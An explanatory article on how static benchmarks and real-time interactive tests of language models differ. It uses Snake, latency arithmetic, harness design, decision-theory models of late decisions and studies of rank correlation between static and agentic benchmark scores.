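# Static benchmarks and interactive, time-pressured tests of language models: what each reveals

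## What static and timed interactive tests measure

Researchers compare language models using benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. In most benchmarks, the model answers written questions and a grader marks the answers. A growing number instead have the model control something, such as a web browser or a video game character, and score the results. According to *System1-Arena* (2026), a study of which decisions fast models can handle, most benchmarks for web agents, text games, customer support and coding pause while the model decides. A few recent benchmarks keep running, so a good decision can arrive too late to help. It is hard to tell whether scores on fixed questions predict performance in an environment that keeps changing, because the two kinds of test differ in several ways at once.

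### A fixed question and its score

In a simple static test, a model receives a mathematics problem whose answer is a whole number. It writes out some working and a final number, and a grading program compares that number with the stored answer. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, says that such a test needs only a prompt, a response and some grading logic. For a coding problem, the grader runs the model's program against tests that the model has not seen. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of reported bugs in Python projects, works this way, and a repair passes only if it fixes the failing tests and breaks none of the others.

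A *static benchmark* is a fixed set of items, each answered once and scored one or zero. The model's overall score is the share of ones. It doesn't depend on how long the model takes to answer or what happens afterward, and no answer changes a later item.

### Three changes, one at a time

The video game Snake shows what happens when these conditions no longer hold. The player steers a snake around a grid. The snake grows by one cell with each piece of food it eats, and dies if it hits a wall, an obstacle or its own body. A tester can easily turn the game into a static item by showing the model one board, asking which direction is safe, and marking the answer.

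If the chosen move takes effect and the model is shown the resulting board, still with no time limit, the test becomes an *interactive evaluation*, in which the model's actions change what it sees next. Russell and Norvig (1995), in the standard textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, call this a nonepisodic environment and note that the agent must think ahead. A move that is safe now may lead into a corridor with no exit. Small error rates also compound. A model that picks a survivable move 99 times in 100 would score 99% on the static item, but if every slip is fatal and the slips are independent, it survives a hundred moves only about 37% of the time.

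The next change is to let the snake keep moving while the model computes. Russell and Norvig call an environment dynamic if it can change while the agent deliberates, and static otherwise. (They apply "static" to environments, so turn-based Snake is static in their sense, although it is not a static benchmark.) They call an environment semidynamic if it stands still but the score depends on the time taken, as in their example of chess with a clock. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists fourteen other benchmarks, of which nine hold the environment still while the model computes, four let it run, and one lets it run for some of its tasks.

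Finally, a second snake on the board would add another agent. Lecture slides from the University of Basel list the presence of other agents separately from whether the world changes during deliberation, and divide those agents into adversarial, cooperative and selfish ones. Whether something counts as another agent or as part of the environment is sometimes a judgment call. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) use a two-player cooking game, Overcooked, but a hand-written script controls the partner and they count it as part of the environment.

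The changes combine freely:

| Test | Moves shape what comes next | World moves during thinking | Other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics question | no | no | no |
| Snake by turns | yes | no | no |
| Snake in real time | yes | yes | no |
| Chess without a clock | yes | no | yes |
| Two snakes in real time | yes | yes | yes |

If a model answers 90% of mathematics questions but does badly at real-time Snake, it may be too slow, or it may be poor at planning a route, in which case it would also do badly at turn-based Snake. The interactive test also requires the model to interpret a board or screenshot and issue commands in the right format. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sorts failed attempts by cause, with three timing-related labels and others for misread screens, misunderstood instructions, faulty reasoning and mouse or keyboard errors. A low interactive score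 therefore does not by itself show an effect of time. Comparing the same model's scores on turn-based and real-time Snake, with the same boards and instructions, would show that effect.

Two benchmarks from 2026 that make this comparison have almost the same name. Pan et al.'s RealtimeBench has 180 tasks in six types of games. Tang et al.'s Realtime-Bench has 50 tasks, 30 on imitation websites and 20 in games.

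### Why a model takes time to reply

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025) divides a request into a wait for the server to schedule it, a "prefill" phase in which the model processes the prompt, and a "decode" phase in which it generates the reply. The hardware can process all the prompt's tokens in parallel, but the model has to generate the reply one token at a time because each new token depends on the ones before it.

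*Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens* (2026) models the two phases with simple formulas:

- prefill time = *ax*² + *bx* + *c*
- decode time = *y* · (*d* + *eB* + *fBx*)

Here *x* is the number of tokens in the prompt, *y* is the number in the reply, and *B* is the number of requests the server processes together. The other letters are constants estimated for a given system. Decode time grows in proportion to the length of the reply. OpenAI's *Latency optimization* gives the rule of thumb that halving the output may roughly halve the wait. The *B* terms mean that a request takes longer when the server processes other customers' requests with it. *SiFAR* (2026) explains that operators accept this slowdown because the machine must load the model's weights from memory for every token, and one load can serve the whole batch.

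Snake in Pan et al.'s RealtimeBench runs at 1.5 moves a second, so each tick (one step of the game) lasts 667 milliseconds. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) gives typical targets for commercial chat services as 500 milliseconds to 2 seconds for the first token and 50 to 100 milliseconds for each later token. Even at the fast end of both ranges, a model can produce only about four tokens per tick, which is enough to name a move such as "left" but not to write out any reasoning for it.

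Reasoning models, which generate a long chain of working before they answer, are even further from meeting such a deadline. According to OpenAI, a model can generate from several hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens for one reply, depending on how hard the problem is. The user does not see these tokens but still has to wait for them. At 64 tokens a second, a rate that Tang and colleagues consider broadly realistic, 300 tokens take about five seconds, or seven moves of the snake. Ten thousand take more than two and a half minutes, or about 234 moves. Developers can shorten the wait by lowering the *reasoning effort*, a setting that controls how long a model reasons before it answers. OpenAI's levels range from "none" to "max", though no single level is available on every model, and Anthropic offers a similar setting. A more radical solution is to use a *decision model*, a fast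 model that picks from listed options and writes no free text.

The rest of the delay has little to do with the model. Artificial Analysis is a company that times commercial models. Its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* cautions that its results include network delay and that its choice of a single Google data centre region may favour some providers. It also distinguishes between the time to the first token, the time to the first token of the actual answer, and the time to the last token. For a reasoning model, the first token may be part of its working. A provider that advertises a quick first token may therefore still be far too slow for Snake, where nothing happens until the model has named a direction.

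Delays also vary from one request to the next. In Snake, Pan and colleagues recorded a median reply time of 0.33 seconds for Jev, a decision model, and 14 seconds for GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model from OpenAI. Xiaomi's MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed, a language model the company promotes for its speed, had a median of 0.55 seconds, which is within one tick. But one in twenty of its replies took 1.39 seconds or longer, which is more than two ticks, and a single late reply can kill the snake.

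### Two loops

The code that turns the environment into model input and the model's output into actions is the *harness*. It also decides what happens when there is no output yet. A harness for Snake by turns amounts to this:

```
repeat until the game ends:
    board = current state of the game
    move  = model(board)              # however long it takes
    advance the game one tick with move
```

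For the real-time version, Wen and colleagues change the loop in two places:

```
repeat until the game ends:
    board = current state of the game
    move  = model(board), waiting at most one tick
    if there is no move yet: move = default action
    advance the game one tick with move
```

The *default action* is what the environment does for the model when no action has arrived in time. In Wen and colleagues' Snake, the snake keeps its direction, and in Overcooked the cook stands idle. Going straight is safe in the middle of an empty board but fatal next to a wall. In Pan and colleagues' game Bird, the model chooses a schedule of wing flaps that continues until its next reply, so a slow model has more to fall back on than in Snake.

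When the loop is short, a model may not finish reasoning before the step ends, and tests handle this differently. Wen and colleagues test both "reactive" agents, whose token budget fits within one step, and "planning" agents, which reason across several steps and return a plan after the board has changed. Pan and colleagues let the request run and apply the reply at the next opportunity.

In one of their recorded games, the model sees the board at tick 201 and chooses left, which is safe. Its reply takes 824 milliseconds. By then tick 202 has passed and the snake, already heading down, has moved one cell. The turn takes effect at tick 203, one row lower than the model intended, and the snake runs into a piece of poisonous decoy food. Pan and colleagues measure both *response latency*, the time from sending the observation to receiving the reply, and *action age*, the time from the observation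 to when the action takes effect. Here the response latency is 824 milliseconds, and the action age is two full ticks, or about 1,333 milliseconds, if the model saw the board exactly on the tick. Whether the snake survives depends on action age, but a table of model speeds contains only response latency.

### Three clocks

With a *paused clock*, the environment does not change while the model computes. This is the first loop, also called turn-based play. With a *running clock*, the environment keeps changing as the model computes, and there are two common ways to decide by how much.

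A *wall clock* advances by the real time the model and its servers take. It comes closest to what a user would experience, but the score then depends on the network and the provider's hardware as well as the model.

A *token clock* advances by a fixed amount for each token the model generates. In Tang et al.'s Realtime-Bench, a reply of *n* tokens delays the action by *n*/κ seconds of simulated time, with κ normally set to 64. At that setting, 300 tokens of reasoning delay the action by 4.7 seconds however busy the server is, so another laboratory can repeat the test on other machines. The token clock makes the test somewhat less realistic, because each token takes the same simulated time whether the model is small and fast or large and slow. Models also divide text into tokens differently, which is one reason Wen and colleagues warn against using their test to compare models from different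 families. Tang and colleagues had to exclude decision models from their token-clock runs because those models do not report output tokens.

"Real time" can mean very different speeds. Wen and colleagues let the game advance one step for every 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, depending on the setting. A token took about 0.047 seconds on the servers of DeepSeek, whose models they used, so their middle setting of 8,000 tokens allowed one move about every six minutes. Pan and colleagues' snake makes about 540 moves in that time. Both tests still put the model under time pressure, because the pressure depends on how much of its thinking fits between moves, and Wen and colleagues were studying models that think at great length. But coping with one of these games doesn't show that a model could cope with the other.

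### How the games are scored

Interactive tests have no answer key, so their designers must choose how to score performance, and their choices differ. In Tang et al.'s Snake task, the model passes if it eats five apples and fails otherwise. Wen and colleagues count apples over at most 100 steps, subtract one if the snake dies, and rescale the result so that the worst outcome they observed is 0 and the best is 1. Pan and colleagues divide the food eaten by a reference target of 85 and multiply by 100. A snake that eats eight pieces and then dies would pass the first test at the fifth apple, score 0.5 on the second, and score 9.4 out of 100 on the third. The boards and speeds also differ, so scores from different benchmarks are not comparable even when the game has the same name.

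Models also behave differently from one attempt to the next. *Pass^k* measures reliability as the share of tasks that a model solves in all of *k* attempts, while *pass@k* is the share it solves at least once. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials. Its chance of succeeding three times in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%, while its chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts is above 98%. This calculation assumes that every task is equally hard for the model. If the model always solved three quarters of the tasks and never solved the rest, its pass^3 would be 75%. Real results lie in between, often nearer the second case. GPT-6 Astra at high effort solved about 43% of Tang and colleagues' tasks per attempt under the wall clock, and its pass^3 was 36%, compared with the 8% that the calculation would give.

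When models play each other, they have an opponent to beat instead of a fixed target to reach. The usual measure is the *Elo rating*, which comes from chess and is computed from wins and losses against rated opponents. The gap between two players' ratings determines the share of the game points each should win. Equally rated players should each win half, while a player rated 200 points higher should win about 76%, and one rated 400 points higher about 91%. After each game, the winner's rating rises and the loser's falls, with larger changes after more surprising results. Two snakes on one board could earn ratings this way, whether they move in turns or in real time. Their ratings would be relative to the other snakes in the pool, so a rating of 1,500 in one pool need not match 1,500 in another unless some players have competed in both.

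## Why a correct decision loses value when it is late

In the Snake game that ended with a late turn into poisonous food, "left" was the right move for the board the model had seen, and a static benchmark would have marked it correct. Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, express the difference as two ways of computing a reward. With their time stamps simplified, these are:

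- static task: *r* = *R*(*a* | *o*)
- latency-sensitive task: *r* = *R*(*a* | *E*(*t* + Δ))

Here *r* is the reward, *R* is the scoring rule and *a* is the action. The vertical bar means "given". In the first formula, *o* is the observation, such as a mathematics question or a description of the board. In the second, *t* is the moment when the model receives the observation, Δ is the time it spends computing, and *E*(*t* + Δ) is the state of the environment when it finishes. For a task with many steps, both formulas become sums over the steps, and the history of earlier observations and actions replaces *o* in the first.

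The second formula contains no penalty for slowness itself. Delay matters only when the state changes in a way that affects the decision. For example, a snake in the middle of an empty board can usually turn left one row later than planned without harm. Kang and colleagues define Δ as the model's computing time. In a game with ticks, Δ should instead be what Pan and colleagues call action age, because the relevant state is the one in which the action takes effect.

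### How long to think

Longer thinking usually improves a decision, but with diminishing returns. In Snake, a model may rule out the fatal moves in a few seconds and spend the rest of its time choosing between moves that are almost equally good. Meanwhile, the chance that the chosen action still suits the situation keeps falling. The expected value of the decision is its quality multiplied by this chance, and it rises at first and then declines.

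Suppose, for illustration, that a model's decision quality after *L* seconds of thought is 1 − exp(−*L*/5), which rises quickly from zero and levels off just below one. Suppose also that the opportunity is still open after *L* seconds with probability exp(−*L*/10).

| Thinking time | Decision quality | Chance of being in time | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.27 |
| 5.5 s | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
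| 20 s | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

The best thinking time is about 5.5 seconds. At that point, a little more thought raises the quality of the decision by the same percentage as it lowers the chance of being in time. If opportunities typically lasted 120 seconds instead of 10, the best time would be about 16 seconds. The right reasoning effort therefore depends on the time available as well as the model, and a setting tuned on static questions, where waiting has no penalty, will tend to be too high for a fast game. Kang and colleagues found that performance also peaked at a middle latency when they compressed models to make them faster in a fighting game and a trading simulation.

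### A break-even example

The same reasoning applies to a choice between two models. As an illustration, let the value of a decision be

value = *q* · exp(−*L*/*T*)

where *q* is the quality of the decision if it took effect at once, from zero to one, *L* is the latency, and *T* is the typical life of an opportunity. More exactly, *T* is the average life of an opportunity that is equally likely to vanish in any given second, however long it has already lasted. After *T* seconds, about 37% of such opportunities are still open.

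Take a slow model with *q* = 0.9 and *L* = 19 seconds, and a fast one with *q* = 0.5 and *L* = 0.5 seconds. The latencies are close to the averages that Pan and colleagues measured over their six games for the reasoning model GPT-6.1-sol and the decision model Jev. The qualities are made up. The two models tie when

*T* = (19 − 0.5) / ln(0.9/0.5) ≈ 31.5 seconds

| Typical life *T* | Slow model | Fast model |
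|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 0.13 | 0.48 |
| 31.5 s | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 120 s | 0.77 | 0.50 |

The fast model's value hardly changes, while the slow model loses 85% of its value when opportunities last only 10 seconds. Scores on a static benchmark would be 0.9 and 0.5, the values the formula approaches as *T* becomes very large.

The break-even point depends on the ratio of the models' qualities as well as the gap in their speeds. If the fast model's quality were 0.8, opportunities would have to last about 157 seconds on average for the slow model to catch up. If it were 0.1, they would have to last only a little over 8 seconds. So a slow model with a large lead on the static test can still do better when opportunities are brief, but a small lead may disappear even when they last two minutes.

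### Hard deadlines

Some opportunities end at a fixed moment. To represent this, we can replace the exponential with a deadline *D*, so that a decision keeps its full quality *q* if *L* is no more than *D* and is worth nothing otherwise. With a deadline of 10 seconds, the slow model scores zero and the fast one scores 0.50. With a deadline of 120 seconds, the slow model scores 0.90 and the fast one still scores 0.50. The ranking still reverses, but now at exactly 19 seconds, when the slow model starts to finish in time, regardless of how large its advantage in quality is.

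Improvements in speed also have different effects under exponential decay and a fixed deadline. If engineers cut the slow model's latency from 19 seconds to 12, its value under exponential decay with *T* = 10 seconds doubles, from 0.13 to 0.27. Under a 10-second deadline, its value remains zero, then jumps to 0.90 if they save another two seconds.

The best amount of thinking also depends on whether opportunities fade gradually or end at a deadline. The model in the earlier table should stop after 5.5 seconds if opportunities fade with *T* = 10 seconds, but if they all end at 10 seconds, it should think for the full 10 and reach a quality of 0.86. In practice it would need a margin, because reply times vary and a model whose median latency equals the deadline misses it half the time.

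In 1995, Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, proved results of this kind for simple agents that choose from a list of decision procedures, each with a known running time and quality. With a fixed deadline, the best program is the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. If every second of delay has the same cost *c*, as when a taxi is waiting, the best program is the one with the highest *q* − *cL*. (The slow model in the example would lose its lead if a second cost more than about 0.022.)

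They also considered random deadlines, as in a mail-sorting machine that has to route each letter before the next one appears. If the deadline follows an exponential distribution with mean *T*, their formula for a single procedure reduces to *q* · exp(−*L*/*T*). The exponential in the break-even example therefore represents a hard deadline whose timing is unknown.

So the average life of an opportunity is not enough to rank the models. If every opportunity lasts exactly 25 seconds, the slow model wins 0.90 to 0.50. If their durations follow an exponential distribution with the same average, the fast model wins 0.49 to 0.42, because 53% of opportunities end before the slow model answers.

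With a random deadline, running both models can also help. An agent could get the fast model's answer first, keep it, and then ask the slow model. With *T* = 10 seconds this is worth 0.53, which is better than either model alone. However, Russell and Subramanian's agent receives a signal when the deadline arrives and can still act on it. An agent without that signal has to decide when to stop waiting, and may wait so long that both answers are too late.

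### The value of further computation

Researchers worked out much of this theory decades before anyone tested language models on video games. In *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987), Horvitz considered a computer in an intensive-care unit that estimates the probability of a disorder while the patient struggles to breathe. The estimate determines whether the computer recommends a dangerous treatment. Horvitz multiplied the value of the estimate, which grows with its precision, by a discount that falls from one towards zero as time passes. The peak of the resulting curve gives the best time to stop computing.

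Horvitz then compared two methods of estimation. One improved quickly at first but flattened out, and the other ended up more precise. The more precise method had the higher peak value in the original case, but the quick one overtook it when the patient's oxygen became critically low. If the patient's blood pressure suddenly collapsed, a stored rule that needed almost no computation could beat both. This is the same reversal as in the break-even example, except that a good enough default can also win when time is very short. His curves were qualitative sketches, not measurements.

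*Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (Horvitz and Rutledge, 1991) quantifies how much value a decision loses when it is delayed. It models the loss as either exponential, like the decay above, or linear, and expresses it in micromorts (one-in-a-million chances of death) per second without treatment. Rutledge supplied the emergency-medicine judgments. The paper's program, Protos, repeatedly estimated whether a little more computation was worth the delay, and recommended an action once it was not. In one case it stopped after 20 seconds, with the probability still uncertain, and recommended the same action that a complete analysis would have.

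An agent should treat a computation like any other action and carry it out only if the expected improvement in the result exceeds the loss from the delay. *Principles of Metareasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1991) developed this general principle under the name "value of computation". However, the agent has to estimate this value before doing the computation, and the estimate takes time as well. Looking just one step ahead, as Protos did, works well if each step improves the result less than the one before and each further delay does at least as much harm as the last. But an agent that looks only one step ahead can stop far too early on a problem where ten seconds of search produce nothing and the eleventh produces the solution.

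Whether an unfinished computation is useful also matters. In *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, Dean and Boddy (1988) imagined a robot that must identify objects on a conveyor belt after they emerge from behind a partition and before they reach the end. They wrote that having the right answer too late is "tantamount to not having it at all", and proposed *anytime algorithms*, which can be interrupted at any point to give an answer and give better answers the longer they run. "One-shot" procedures, by contrast, give no answer until they finish. They can do well if the time available hardly varies, but poorly if it varies a lot.

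A reasoning model returns a move to the harness only when it finishes, even if its working contains the right move after two seconds. The smooth curve of quality against thinking time therefore compares settings chosen in advance. It doesn't mean that a harness can interrupt the model halfway and get half the benefit.

### Acting on an old observation

Work on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, suggests that an agent can partly compensate for delay, whereas the theory so far treats speed as the only remedy. In *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Ramstedt and Pal (2019) point out that the field's standard framework assumes the world does not change while the agent selects an action. In their alternative, the agent has exactly one time step to decide. It sees the state at step *t*, and its choice takes effect at step *t* + 1. Until then, its previous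 action continues to affect the world.

They proved that this is equivalent to turn-based play in a modified environment whose state includes the action already under way. For Snake, this would mean telling the model which move is pending as well as what the board looks like, because two identical boards with different pending moves will differ by the time the next move takes effect.

In simulated control tasks, a standard learning algorithm called Soft Actor-Critic did worse in real time than in turn-based versions. An algorithm that Ramstedt and Pal designed around the one-step delay outperformed it in both settings, so part of the loss came from a design that didn't account for the delay and could be recovered with a better one. But their proof applies only to a delay of exactly one step. If a language model takes two ticks to reply on one occasion and ten on the next, it is harder to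 predict what the board will look like when its move takes effect.

Computer vision researchers turned the idea into a scoring method. An object detector is a program that draws boxes around objects such as cars and pedestrians, and a standard test compares those boxes with the frame it analysed. In *Towards Streaming Perception*, Li, Wang and Ramanan (2020) instead played street video at 30 frames a second and, at every frame, compared the detector's most recent output with where the objects were at that moment. This is the same as Kang and colleagues' second formula, except that a list of boxes replaces the action.

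An accurate detector that took 700 milliseconds per frame scored 38.0 on the standard test but 6.2 on the streaming one. Both scores are average precision, where 100 is perfect. By the time the detector had finished with a frame, 21 more had gone by. A detector that took 31 milliseconds, fast enough to keep up with the video, scored 6.0 on the streaming test because it missed too many objects. The best single detector took 57 milliseconds and scored 12.0. With real programs and real video, the streaming score therefore peaked at an intermediate speed, although the slow detector's drop shows only what happens on busy streets at that frame rate.

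Li and colleagues then added a simple forecast of where each object would be when the detector finished. Together with a scheduler that sometimes waited for a new frame instead of processing one that would soon be out of date, this raised the score to 16.7. A slower detector, with a latency of 93 milliseconds, then became the best choice and raised the score to 17.8. An agent that can predict how the world will change can take longer to think, so the best latency depends on the agent's forecasting as well as on the time pressure. Even with unlimited simulated processors, the score reached only 20.3, about half of what the accurate detector achieved when time did not count.

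Extra speed eventually stops helping. *Real-time Object Detection for Streaming Perception* (2022) notes that if a detector finishes within one frame interval, its output is always compared with the next frame. Its lag is then constant and easier to predict, but no detector can eliminate it under this scoring rule.

### From possible reversals to actual ones

The formula *q* · exp(−*L*/*T*) simplifies real tasks. It treats a late decision as worthless at worst, but the late turn in Snake was fatal, and going straight might have been safe. It also covers only one decision at a time. Over a minute, the slow model in the example makes about three decisions and the fast one 120. If another opportunity is always available and each decision can use only one, the fast model gains about 60 units of value in that minute even at *T* = 120 seconds, compared with 2.4 for the slow model. But the outcome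 of a game may depend on a single decision that the fast model gets wrong however many times it tries.

A mathematics benchmark does not measure *q* either, because *q* is the model's performance at the same game with the clock paused. *T* is just as hard to determine, since it changes from moment to moment during a game.

A reversal also requires the model that does better with the clock paused to be the slower one, and the opportunities to be short enough to cancel its advantage. If that model is also faster, it leads at every value of *T*, and a static test of the right skill would rank the two correctly. How often reversals happen depends on the models and tasks being compared, so it has to be measured and cannot be calculated from a formula alone.

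## Do static scores put models in the same order as interactive tests?

Researchers score the same models on both kinds of test and compare the rankings. Their results range from close agreement to almost no relationship. Much of the difference comes from which questions and models they used.

The usual measure of agreement is a *rank correlation*, which is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and near 0 if they are unrelated. One version, Kendall's τ, compares the models two at a time:

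τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

If two tests rank five models identically except that the top two are swapped, nine of the ten pairs are in the same order and Kendall's τ is 0.8. Spearman's coefficient, which depends on how many places each model moves, is 0.9. Some studies instead report Pearson's *r*, which measures how closely the scores themselves follow a straight line.

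### Scores that rise together

A model that does well on one static benchmark usually does well on others, even in unrelated subjects. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a positive correlation between every pair of benchmarks it compares, and in a set of five, a single underlying factor explains 90% of the variation between models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that one factor explains 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. The psychologist Charles Spearman described a similar pattern in human test scores in 1904 and attributed it to general intelligence. The pattern in language models allows the research group Epoch AI to merge many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

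Models can still have particular strengths. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval, a programming test, and MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult academic knowledge, although some of its figures rest on as few as five models. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. These gaps are small, and *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives Fable 5.1 an overall score of 166, so Epoch's figures for a single model can differ by as much as the overall gap between these two models.

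Interactive tests may or may not follow the same pattern. Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, examined this with 14 models, 19 static benchmarks and four agentic ones, in which a model works through a task in many steps with tools. One of the four was GAIA, a test for general assistants. The other three were about software, including SWE-bench Verified. (Its grader marks only the final repair, but on the way the model reads files, runs commands and sees the results, so the test is interactive.)

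For each agentic benchmark, Song and colleagues searched for the static questions on which models' success best tracked their agentic scores. They then fitted a regression to the answers and used it to predict the score of a model left out of both steps. With about 100 questions, the predictions were off by less than 4 percentage points on average. The Spearman correlation between predicted and actual scores was above 0.80, and the predictions put about 85% of model pairs in the right order. That corresponds to a τ of about 0.70, or about 14 wrong pairs out of 91.

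This is good evidence that models' answers to static questions contain most of the information needed to rank the models on untimed agentic tasks. The published score on any one static benchmark may not work as well, because Song and colleagues selected questions for this purpose from benchmarks that contain almost 60,000, using a different set for each target.

### Weak correlations with agentic tests

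Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025) found nearly the opposite in *APTBench*, with 12 models. They compared each *base model*, which has learned to continue text but not yet to follow instructions, with its finished version. The base model's scores came from three of the best-known static benchmarks, MMLU (academic knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics) and EvalPlus (programming). The finished version's scores came from agentic benchmarks covering software repair, command-line work and customer service. The correlations between the two sets of scores were weak and mostly negative.

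Six of the models scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU, but their scores on SWE-bench Verified were spread over 30 points. The base version of GLM-4.5 scored below 80 on GSM8K, while the base versions of DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi-K2 scored above 92. All three finished models were nevertheless about equally good at software repair.

The study by Qin and colleagues shows that early static scores are a poor guide to how well a model will later perform as an agent, but it does not show that knowledge makes a model a worse agent. Each model went through much more training between the two measurements, and some developers train much harder for agentic work than others. The scores also came from developers' own reports, which often omit a benchmark, so each correlation covers a different and smaller set of models. Song and colleagues took both measurements on finished models, which makes the prediction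 easier.

Qin and colleagues then wrote almost 6,000 static questions from records of successful agentic work. A typical question gives the task and the first few steps, and asks the model to pick the best next step from a list. Base models' scores on these questions correlated strongly with their later results on SWE-bench Verified. Some of the questions come from the same collection of software bugs as that benchmark, which would strengthen the correlation, but scores on the web research questions also correlated strongly with the SWE-bench Verified results.

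Both studies suggest that the content of a static test matters more than its format. A fixed question can test whether a model knows what to do next. But Qin and colleagues' questions start from someone else's successful work, so they don't test whether a model would recover from its own mistakes.

### Which skills the games share with static tests

Video games are less like a written exam than software repair is. *LMGAME-BENCH* (2025) tests 13 models on six games and compares the results of eight of them with their ranks on 20 established benchmarks. By Spearman correlation, results on Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse, correlate with those on mathematics and programming benchmarks. Results on Tetris and the number puzzle 2048 correlate with those on pattern-recognition tests, and results on the courtroom game Ace Attorney correlate with those on a language test.

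The paper also breaks the scores down into hidden abilities. The method approximates a model's score on a test as a sum over a few abilities *k*:

score ≈ Σ (model's strength in *k*) × (test's weight on *k*)

The method finds both sets of numbers from the scores alone, with no abilities defined in advance. One of the four abilities it found has large weights on language and general knowledge, another on programming, a third on puzzles, and the last on physical reasoning. Sokoban draws on the puzzle and physical reasoning abilities, and Ace Attorney draws mainly on the language and knowledge ability. These labels are only interpretations, because many different sets of abilities would reproduce the same scores equally well.

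Finally, the paper predicts each game's ranking from the models' ranks in five categories of static test. It reports the fit for more than one choice of categories:

| Game | *r* with language, physics, vision, mathematics, coding | *r* with knowledge, puzzles, vision, mathematics, coding |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Candy Crush | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Ace Attorney | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Tetris | 0.83 | 0.94 |
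| Super Mario Bros. | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| 2048 | 0.25 | 0.73 |

The high values are weaker evidence than they appear, because each prediction fits five weights and an offset to only eight models. An ordinary regression of that size would typically reach an *r* of about 0.85 even if the five categories were random numbers. *LMGAME-BENCH* doesn't allow negative weights, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. The increase from 0.25 to 0.73 for the game 2048 may mean that the game requires puzzle-solving, or only that the result depends heavily on which categories are included.

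A training experiment in the same paper is more informative because it changes one thing at a time. Training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on a simplified Sokoban raised its success rate at the game from 11% to 24%, and its success rate in WebShop, a simulated online shop, from 7% to 19%. Its GSM8K score barely changed, from 89.5% to 89.0%. Training on GSM8K alone improved the model's mathematics but did little for Sokoban. Scores on two tests can therefore correlate across models because developers improve many skills at once, even when the tests measure skills that training can change separately.

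Momentè, Suglia and colleagues (2025), in *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests*, compared static tests and games indirectly. They tested eight open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on two static benchmarks (MMLU and BBH, a collection of reasoning problems), a set of word and dialogue games, and narrow tests of single abilities, such as logical reasoning and working memory. They then calculated Kendall's τ between scores on the narrow tests and scores on the benchmarks and games.

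In one game, Private/Shared, the model plays a customer who helps a service agent fill in a form. After each turn, someone asks the customer what the agent already knows. Scores in this game had a correlation (τ) of 0.98 with a test of emotional intelligence but only 0.33 with logical reasoning, while MMLU scores had a correlation of 0.36 with emotional intelligence and 0.93 with logical reasoning. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B did about equally well on the static benchmarks but very differently in several of the games.

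Other contrasts in the study are weaker. Momentè and colleagues report that working memory correlates significantly with games and not with static benchmarks, but the coefficients are 0.62 for the game Private/Shared and 0.50 for the benchmark MMLU. The eight models form only 28 pairs, so reversing the order of two pairs would be more than enough to erase the difference between the two coefficients.

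### What distorts the correlations

Nearly all of these studies test too few models to measure the correlation precisely. With eight models, an observed correlation of 0.70 has a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.94. With 14 models the interval is 0.27 to 0.90, and with 156 it is 0.61 to 0.77. Even these intervals are too narrow, because they treat the models as independent when several usually come from the same company.

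Correlations also shrink when the models have similar scores, so a static test may separate good models from poor ones well and still fail to order the best. Suppose a static test and an interactive one correlate at 0.80 across all models, and the leading models' static scores have a quarter of the spread. If the relationship is otherwise the same, the correlation among the leading models is about 0.32. Something like this probably happened with the six models that scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU.

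When models score near the top of a benchmark, much of their order is due to chance. AIME 2025, a mathematics competition that many developers use as a benchmark, has 30 questions, and a model that can solve 90% of such questions will often score five or six percentage points above or below that.

Static tests can reach that point quickly. When Phan and colleagues (2025) introduced *Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, the best model scored 8%. Less than two years later, in November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, though that model could use tools, which may account for some of the difference. Scores on interactive tests can also approach the maximum. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty.

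The opposite problem occurs when an interactive test is too hard. When *LMGAME-BENCH* gave models only screenshots, seven of the ten that could read images scored zero at Sokoban, so those seven could not be ranked against each other. With a harness that described the board in text and kept notes on earlier moves, only four of the ten scored zero. A weak correlation with static scores can therefore be due more to the harness than to the models.

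Game scores are also noisy. In Super Mario Bros., GPT-4.1 averaged 2,126 points over three runs, with a standard deviation of 1,778. *LMGAME-BENCH* leaves the game out of its main correlation analysis because of this noise. If half the variance in a game's scores came from luck, even a static benchmark that perfectly predicted the rest would correlate with those scores at only about 0.71.

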